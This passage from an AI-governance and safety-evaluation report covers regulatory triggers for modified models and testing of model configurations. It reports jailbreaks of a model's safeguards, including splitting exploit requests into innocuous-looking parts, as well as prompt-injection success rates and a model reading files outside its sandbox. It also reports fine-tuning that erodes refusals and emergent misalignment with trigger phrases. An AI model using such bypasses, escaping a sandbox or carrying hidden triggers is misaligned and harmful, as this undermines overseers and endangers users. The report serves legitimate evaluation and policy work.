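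A new version within the same lifecycle still has to be assessed. Providers have to assess risk continuously and keep their documentation current. The guidelines also suggest more thorough assessment at regular intervals and before key decisions. In practice, a provider updates its existing report for a fine-tuned version instead of writing a new one.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. It becomes the provider of the modified version only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

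If a model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A security firm that fine-tunes the model with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP uses one two-thousandth of the threshold.

If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. In this example, that is a sixth of the threshold based on the original figure.

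The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. This is reasonable for changes that add knowledge or skills, but computation is a poor measure of lost safeguards. Training a model to stop refusing can take very little computation and still change the risk a lot. The written principle could cover such a case, since it mentions systemic risk and the threshold is only "indicative". But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly. It says that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third, and that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. A firm that removes refusals with little computation would have a decent argument that it isn't a provider.

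Under the guidelines, who counts as the modifier can also depend on who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's API but never holds the weights, OpenAI might count as the modifier and would then have to cover the change in its own assessment.

A company that becomes a provider generally has to document only its modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must take on the risk assessment duties and notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold. Changing a prompt, a tool or a classifier setting may use no training computation, in which case it would never reach the threshold.

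### "Substantially modified" models in US state law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

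New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words and applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So a business that connects a model to its own tools through an API wouldn't have to report.

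Illinois has a separate measure, SB 315. Its wording and date of application may differ from California's, so a developer needs to check both.

The California and New York wording clearly covers a new model, and should also cover heavy retraining that makes an existing model much more capable. For other changes, much depends on the developer. New York requires large developers to publish a framework explaining when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York copied its framework requirements from California's law.

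A large developer can therefore write a precise rule or a vague one. Outsiders could check whether it had followed a rule that removing a classifier for more than 100 organisations counts as a substantial modification, but not whether it had kept a promise to consider all relevant factors. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches. New York may eventually provide more detail, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

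Neither law makes clear whether changing only a classifier requires a new report. One argument against requiring one is that the laws refer to a modified *model*, and switching off separate software doesn't modify the model. Much of the required report, such as the supported languages and types of output, would also stay the same. The argument for requiring one is that these laws are about catastrophic risk, which in California includes a model's role in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Removing a classifier could affect that risk more than another round of training would. It might also make the published description of the model's intended uses out of date.

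The literal reading seems a bit stronger, so a developer could probably defend not publishing a new report. The answer is less clear for a fine-tuned version that refuses less. Its weights have changed, but it is unclear whether "substantially" refers to the amount of training, the gain in capability or the increase in risk.

| Change | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| New model | New Model Report | Clearly covered |
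| Further training by the developer that greatly increases capability | Same model; assessment and updated report before release | Very likely covered |
| Fine-tuning that mainly reduces refusals | Same model; update if it undermines the justification | Unclear |
| New tools or more inference compute | Update if the change is material | Unclear |
| Classifier switched off for vetted users | Probably an update, unless the report already justified it | Unclear, but the literal wording suggests not |
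| Classifier tightened | Normally no update | Probably not covered |

The EU Code can require a developer to repeat part of its risk assessment before a change goes live, whereas the state trigger requires it to publish a report. According to Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they assess risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. But whether a relaxed variant gets new tests still depends heavily on what the developer has committed to in its framework.

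### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two configurations of one model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable had stronger safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders had access to Mythos. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

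The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it later named the weaker models that had reproduced the results.

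Both configurations at first got the same treatment, even though the reported bypass concerned safeguards on only one of them. The other may have raised a separate concern. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions reports that US officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with *fewer* safeguards, to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget, citing Semafor, puts the number of these organisations at more than 100. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was still offline. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with the new classifier.

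This order makes sense if the decision depended on who would use the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Since that version had fewer technical safeguards, he was presumably relying largely on the choice of partners. Fable 5 was open to the public, so its users were not vetted in this way.

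It is less clear whether the new classifier made Fable 5 acceptable. It stopped the reported bypass almost every time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. But Anthropic also says that government testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". During the same weeks, the company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and more joint research. Any of these could have influenced the decision.

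The case is therefore weak evidence about how much risk each configuration posed. But it shows that authorities can approve a relaxed variant for named users while the stricter public version remains unavailable.

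## Choosing which configurations to test

A developer with twelve live configurations rarely has time to run every test on all of them. A good working rule is to measure capability on the least safeguarded configuration, measure safeguards on the configurations that users face, and use those results as evidence about the rest. This works well for dangerous capabilities when the weights are identical, but less well for behaviour, because a new system prompt, fallback or scaffold can make behaviour better or worse, and developers often can't predict which.

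### The logic of the rule

If refusals or classifiers interfere with a capability test, the developer will underestimate what someone could do after getting round them. For example, Anthropic tested whether models could run a simulated social media influence campaign lasting several weeks. At the hardest level, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The fully trained models refused to take part, so testing only those would not have measured their ability.

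Safeguard tests have the opposite problem: if testers leave out a classifier, they measure protections that no user has.

The proxy argument for capability assumes that safeguards only take abilities away. If that is true, a model's score on a dangerous task with safeguards off is at least as high as its score with any set of safeguards, so one test gives a ceiling for every configuration with those weights. If the ceiling is low enough, the developer can stop there. If it isn't, the developer has to show that the safeguards work, separately for each set it offers.

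This depends on several assumptions:

- **Same weights.** Further training can change both abilities and refusals, so fine-tuned versions need their own tests.
- **No hidden cost to removing safeguards.** The version without them must be at least as good at the task as the one users get.
- **Strong enough test conditions.** The testers' tools, scaffold and effort settings must be at least as good as any user's.
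- **Matching safeguards.** Safeguard tests must use the same system prompt, classifiers and fallback that users have.
- **Realistic requests.** Real attackers' requests must trigger the safeguards about as often as the test requests do.

The hypothetical developer from earlier had eight live configurations of its main model, made from two classifier levels, two system prompts and two tool sets. It tested all four configurations at the strict classifier level and none at the intermediate level. It would have been much better to use those four tests to try both prompts at both classifier levels, always with the larger tool set. The developer could then argue that the search-only configurations are no easier to misuse than the ones it tested. One more test with the classifiers off would give a capability ceiling for all eight.

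### Capability tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 through the API with all safeguards off. One test required the model to turn known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. These results are directly relevant to a vetted customer without the cyber classifiers, and they give an upper bound on the cyber capability available to everyone else.

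Anthropic didn't report cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1, the public version. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all these tests, and most interfaces send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore inferred that Fable 5.1 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no additional help on cyber tasks.

This argument is reasonable for people who ask openly for an exploit but weaker for people who hide their aim. Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for published vulnerabilities. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing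 parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable's help. That may be right, and running the same sessions without Fable 5.1 would test it.

The inference also doesn't cover tasks that the classifiers allow on purpose, such as looking for vulnerabilities in source code. On those tasks, Fable 5.1's users should get the new model's own answers. The improvement may be small. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. But Anthropic's argument uses Opus 4.8 as the baseline, so the relevant comparison is with that model.

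In biology, Anthropic used the earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores in expert red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests about known weapons, because refusals interfered with the testing. It ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final model. The snapshot came from an earlier point in training than the released model and lacked harmlessness training.

Anthropic describes the snapshot as representative, but a helpful-only version doesn't necessarily show the most a model can do. This one still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Experts also found errors in its plans, including doses it had guessed and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1 itself, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

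Anthropic partly relied on such weaknesses when it judged that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons. If the released model makes fewer of these mistakes, the helpful-only results understate its risk. A developer could check by giving both versions harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as planning an experiment on a safe organism. Neither version should refuse these tasks, so similar scores would greatly strengthen the case for using the helpful-only model as a proxy for the released one.

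### What a system prompt changes

Anthropic tested responses to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests on the API without a system prompt, and again on claude.ai with a nearly final version of the prompt that users would get.

| Test of the 5.1 model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
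| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about elections | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The first row shows about an elevenfold difference in failures. Out of 10,000 such requests, the model would give about 533 harmful responses on the API and 47 on claude.ai. These aren't failure rates for ordinary use, since every request in the test was harmful and Anthropic graded the answers conservatively. The prompt also made no clear difference to the election conversations, so its benefit doesn't carry over from one subject to another.

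The system prompt also changed how the models ranked. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five models Anthropic compared, below Opus 5's 96.34%. On claude.ai, it scored higher than Opus 5's 98.54% and almost the same as Fable 5. A developer that shows a new model is safer than the old one under one system prompt can't assume it is safer under another.

In both columns, Anthropic left out the additional classifiers and monitoring that it uses in production, which should stop some of the harmful responses.

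A business that writes its own system prompt creates another configuration, whose results may not fall between those in the two columns. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. A badly chosen prompt could therefore make the model behave worse than it does with no prompt. Anthropic can't test every customer's prompt, but it could test a few typical ones and a deliberately permissive one. A business should still test its own prompt if its users may be vulnerable.

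### When fallback makes a product less safe

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. For example, an email could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages. Anthropic reported testing Fable 5.1 against these attacks with the cyber and biology classifiers on and fallback working as it does for the public.

In one coding test, an automated attacker built by the AI security company Gray Swan succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts. Of the requests that received a valid response, the cyber classifier had sent 95% to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests, and no attack on them succeeded. Gray Swan then used a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Every success again came through Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests.

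A classifier meant to prevent misuse seems to have made the agent easier to hijack. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier determined which requests each model answered and may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier attacks. To find out, a tester would have to run all the attacks against the same weights with the cyber classifier off. Anthropic would probably have to run this test itself, because it now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on for security reasons.

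The effect of fallback on attack success varies a lot between tests. In a browser test, fallback models handled about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. On another Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often with fallback (1 of 1,653 runs) and without it (4 of 5,471).

Separate protections against prompt injection cut the two success rates in the coding tests to 2.05% and 12.80%. But a vetted customer with the cyber classifier off couldn't rely on Fable's coding results, because they mostly measure how well Opus 4.8 resists attack. The customer's own configuration might resist attack considerably better.

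Anthropic found a similar but smaller effect in its automated behavioural audit, which looks for misaligned behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Fable 5.1 with fallback was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. According to Anthropic, the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, though they may also have been less able to help with them. A developer should test for this sort of behaviour both with and without the model's production classifiers.

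### One name for several configurations

A reader who wants to reuse these results has to work out what Anthropic tested each time. The name "Mythos 5.1" has a different meaning in different parts of the system card:

| Part of the system card | What "Mythos 5.1" refers to |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The product for vetted users, with certain safeguards relaxed |
| Explanation of the evaluations | A model that "has no safeguards" |
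| Biology | The final model, with several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Cyber capability | The model on the API with all safeguards off |
| Harmful requests | The model on the API with no system prompt or additional production safeguards |
| Misuse of coding agents | The model with the standard Claude Code system prompt but no additional safeguards |
| Alignment | Mostly the model itself, under various scaffolds and system prompts |

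Anthropic also uses the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 interchangeably in its sections on harmful requests and agents, unless it says otherwise. In the election results, the row for Mythos 5.1 includes a claude.ai score that came from Fable 5.1. When an outside tester found the model reading files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), Anthropic attributed this to Mythos 5.1 in the summary and to Fable 5.1 later.

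The choice of name hardly matters for a pure capability result, since the weights are identical. It matters for the sandbox incident because a reader can't tell from the name which classifiers were active. A developer could avoid the problem by listing the snapshot, system prompt, classifiers, fallback and inference settings next to each result.

### Reasoning settings and GPT-5.5 Pro

Many models can work through a problem in intermediate text, often called thinking, before they answer. Turning thinking off can change test results substantially, even though the model's weights stay the same. When Gray Swan's attacker targeted Opus 5 in a computer-use test, it succeeded in 5 of 2,800 attempts with thinking on and 100 with thinking off. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Opus 5 did slightly worse with thinking on, while Sonnet 5 did much better. Testing one model therefore doesn't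 reliably show whether thinking will help or hurt another.

Anthropic also disclosed an error in its earlier system cards. Some runs that Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the API's default had changed. Anyone comparing these runs with the ones labelled "with thinking" could have concluded that the setting made little difference. Testers should therefore record the settings the system actually used, as well as the ones they intended.

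GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses parallel test-time compute, which roughly means that it works on several attempts at once before it answers. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

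This argument uses results from the weaker setting as a proxy for the stronger one, so the results for GPT-5.5 can't set an upper limit on Pro's capabilities. Suppose one attempt at a difficult exploit works 5% of the time, and the system can tell when an attempt has worked. The probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, so the gain would probably be smaller, but it could still be large enough to matter.

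The proxy is more convincing for refusals, because a model that almost always refuses a request will also refuse in most of its parallel attempts. However, the system might select the one attempt that complied because it is the most complete answer. OpenAI's approach is sensible if its separate tests cover hacking and other tasks where success is easy to check, but the word "materially" leaves the company to decide whether they do.

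A developer can also check how accurate its proxies are. To estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had the new model write a new last reply. It checked this method by comparing GPT-5.4 Thinking's real replies with resampled ones, and found that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The same check would work for variants. If a developer has tested two configurations directly, it can see how well the results for one would have predicted the results for the other.

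### How scaffolds affect safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores from a bare model still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The study covered six models as they were in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered questions in four ways:

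- **Direct.** The model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent.** A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts without seeing the whole question, and a final call combines their answers.

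Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy test measures whether a model agrees with opinions just because the user holds them. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look suspicious. After excluding invalid records, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

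| Scaffold | Safe answers | Change from direct, in percentage points (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, is used here for the average number of questions someone would have to send through a scaffold to get one more unsafe answer than by asking the model directly. It equals 1 divided by the drop in the safety rate, which for map-reduce is 1 ÷ 0.073, or about 14. "Harm" is a bit strong, since a wrong answer about a popular myth counts as unsafe. The number also depends on the mix of questions. For map-reduce it was 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, while scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench questions rose by 8.4 points.

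The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's overall score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, but raised Llama 4's by 0.9. On the sycophancy test, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

A better overall score can also hide a worse result on the requests that matter most for misuse. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the unsafe prompts when asked directly, but only 83.2% under map-reduce. Gringras didn't establish the cause, but one possible explanation is that each call receives only part of the request, much as Fable 5.1 wasn't given the overall aim when Trajectory Labs split up its tasks.

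#### How much came from the question format

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In the calls that worked on the parts, the model then had to answer an open-ended question, although it had the options again in the final call.

In a separate experiment on 220 matched questions, Gringras found that format alone could change scores a lot. Models scored 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy questions when these were open-ended rather than multiple-choice, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 points higher on BBQ. On MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison, they scored 9.2 points lower in open-ended form. Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

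To see how much of the map-reduce loss came from the missing options, Gringras put them back into every call. Five models each answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
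| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options explain between none and about nine-tenths of the loss on these two benchmarks, depending on the model. These shares are approximate because the new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options. There is no single figure for how much of the overall 7.3-point drop came from format.

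#### What a developer can take from the study

Scaffolds can also change results by adding instructions. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold looked for biased answers, among other faults. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the correct response was that the passage didn't contain it. In a follow-up that kept the number of calls fixed, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered Mistral's BBQ score by 22.0 points and Opus 4.6's by only 2.3. Longer chains of calls with mild instructions changed scores by less than 4 points, so the wording seems to matter more than the length.

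Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. This is hard with dozens of configurations, but the study's findings suggest an easier first step, which is to log what each call in a scaffold receives. If the scaffold removes part of the request or adds instructions about how to judge it, the developer should test the scaffold directly. Otherwise, a short check on each model may be enough.

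The study has important limits. Its scaffolds were simpler than most commercial ones, and its models are no longer the newest. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though the drop for map-reduce was still 5.6 points without that model. The benchmarks also don't measure help with weapons or hacking, where the size of the effects could be quite different. But the results do show that an average effect close to zero, like the one for the multi-agent scaffold, isn't enough to justify a proxy argument for a particular model.

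### When proxy evidence is good enough

The grades below are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume identical weights. "Strong" means a developer can normally reuse the earlier result with a short explanation. "Weak" means the developer should run a small direct test first, and "unusable" means the developer needs to run a new test.

| Change from the tested configuration | Proxy evidence about capability | Proxy evidence about safeguards and behaviour |
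|---|---|---|
| Classifier loosened or removed | Strong, if the capability tests ran with safeguards off | Unusable for the misuse it blocked; weak for other behaviour |
| Released model instead of an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Weak, unless both do equally well on harmless versions of the tasks | Unusable |
| Different system prompt | Strong, if the tests already used good prompts | Unusable for refusal rates and sensitive conversations |
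| Different fallback model | Strong for the main model's ceiling | Unusable where requests often fall back |
| Fewer tools | Strong | Weak |
| A powerful new tool | Unusable for tasks where the tool helps | Unusable if it brings in content that the classifiers haven't screened before |
| Less reasoning effort, or thinking off | Strong as a ceiling | Weak, and unusable for prompt injection |
| More reasoning effort or parallel attempts | Weak, and unusable where the system can check its own success | Weak |
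| Scaffold that passes on the whole request and adds no new instructions | Weak, unless the tests used an equally good scaffold | Weak |
| Scaffold that splits requests or adds instructions about safety | Weak | Unusable |

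## Testing fine-tuned versions

The grades in the table above apply only to versions with identical weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Loosening a classifier lets more of the model's answers reach the user but doesn't change how the model responds to a given input. Fine-tuning can change the model's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the training data. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts could also make it more likely to explain how to build a weapon.

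A safety result from the original model is weak evidence about a fine-tuned version. Researchers have measured large side effects from fine-tuning, mostly in small models whose weights anyone can download. These effects vary so much with the model, data and training method that they are a poor guide to how much a particular commercial model would change.

### Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples

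Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 100 examples at a time from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The examples contained no harmful content or refusals. They then sent each model the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and another AI model judged whether the replies were unsafe.

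The researchers started from three versions of each model: the released one and two that they had given extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
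| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

Four of the six models had a perfect refusal score before fine-tuning, and all four gave unsafe replies to more than half of the requests afterward. A good refusal score on the original model therefore doesn't show that it will still refuse after further training.

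The models' other skills declined much less than their safety. After training on Alpaca, the released Llama's score on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen's score went from 85.9% to 85.2%. Qwen's rate of unsafe replies had risen about ninefold, but a team that checked only BoolQ would have seen almost nothing wrong.

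These results come from training that changed all the weights. Many people instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Llama gave unsafe replies to only 2.4% of requests, fewer than before, and Qwen to 4.5%. After 5,000 examples, the figures rose to 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen.

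Guo and colleagues think refusal depends on a narrow set of computations near the end of the model, which turn the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. To test this, they copied the final layer's activity from a safety-trained Llama into its fine-tuned version. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. The fine-tuned model apparently still had the information it needed to refuse, which would explain why it lost so much safety while keeping most of its knowledge.

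Safety doesn't decline evenly during training either. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far Qwen3-8B's weights moved, as they trained it on 5,000 Dolly examples, in the direction that training on harmful material would push them. At first the weights moved quickly, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, and the score dropped below 1. If other models behave like this, a short extra round of training could do more damage than all the training before it, so a developer needs to test the final weights rather than an intermediate snapshot.

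### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have side effects other than the loss of refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and later published the work in *Nature*.

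The 20% figure is for questions that the researchers had picked out because they showed the effect well, and the rate was lower on a broader set. But three of their other findings matter a lot for testing:

- When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect went away. The code was the same, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference.
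- The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could have missed the problem.
- When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present.

These results matter for cyber variants because a developer that wants a model to write exploits will probably train it on exploits. The security class result suggests that such training is less risky if the examples make clear that the user has permission. Relying on this without testing would be unwise, since the experiment used much simpler code than a commercial cyber model would be trained on.

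### Models that people have already published

Researchers who fine-tune models themselves can choose conditions that produce a large effect. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face, the main website for open models. Their main set has 14 models, each based on Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B. They used 15 public benchmarks to measure resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability.

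Compared with Meta's own instruction-trained model, eight other Llama models scored on average 4.9 points lower on harmful requests, 4.8 points lower on cyber misuse and 9.5 points lower on general ability. However, one of the eight is the base Llama-3.2-1B, which had no safety training to lose because Meta hadn't yet trained it to follow instructions. Without it, the average drops are about 3.1, 0.6 and 9.0 points. So the seven derivatives lost much more general ability than safety, which is the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found.

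Results also varied widely around the averages. One derivative scored 29.9 points worse on cyber misuse, while another, a cybersecurity agent, scored 16.2 points better. In the Qwen family, the average score on harmful requests didn't fall, and the main problem was that the models refused too many harmless requests.

The Llama set in Han and Takahashi's audit includes a model whose makers had deliberately weakened its refusals, yet its score on harmful requests was only 1.9 points lower. Either the original model refused fairly few harmful requests or the benchmarks aren't very sensitive to lost refusals. The sample also isn't random, since Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation. Their audit is decent evidence that fine-tuned models vary widely, but weaker evidence about how much safety a typical one loses.

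### Whether this applies to large hosted models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the models that OpenAI and Anthropic host. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models.

There is some direct evidence that large hosted models can change in similar ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first demonstration that harmless data could make a model comply with more harmful requests also used what was then a frontier model. But both models are now old, and newer ones have had different safety training. Hosted models also usually have classifiers around them that downloaded models lack.

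It seems reasonable to assume that fine-tuning can damage the safety of a large hosted model, without assuming a rise as large as 6% to 75%. A developer can test this on its own model with fairly little effort, by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples and repeating its existing refusal tests. Even a small rise in compliance with dangerous requests could matter, because a frontier model is likely to give much better help than an 8-billion-weight model.

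### A developer's own version: GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI has released several cyber models trained from its general models. In May 2026, it described the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version on 22 June and described it as "both more permissive and more capable". The full version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, while GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, with scores of 85.6% and 81.8% respectively.

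The name stayed the same, so someone who had assessed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May could easily have assumed in July that the results still applied.

| Version | What the training was for, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's cyber rating | Own system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, May 2026 | Fewer refusals | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber full version, June | Fewer refusals and more capability | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
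| GPT-5.6 Cyber, August | Fewer refusals and more capability on some specialised tasks | High | Promised for "a later date" |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Finding vulnerabilities, testing exploits and helping with fixes | Critical | Yes |

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, a successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The page lists only recent documents, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5-Cyber or GPT-5.6 Cyber ever had its own card. GPT-5.5's card can't substitute for one on GPT-5.5-Cyber, because OpenAI updated it on 24 April, before the cyber preview existed, and its argument for reusing results for GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't extend to a model with changed weights.

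#### Separating skill from willingness

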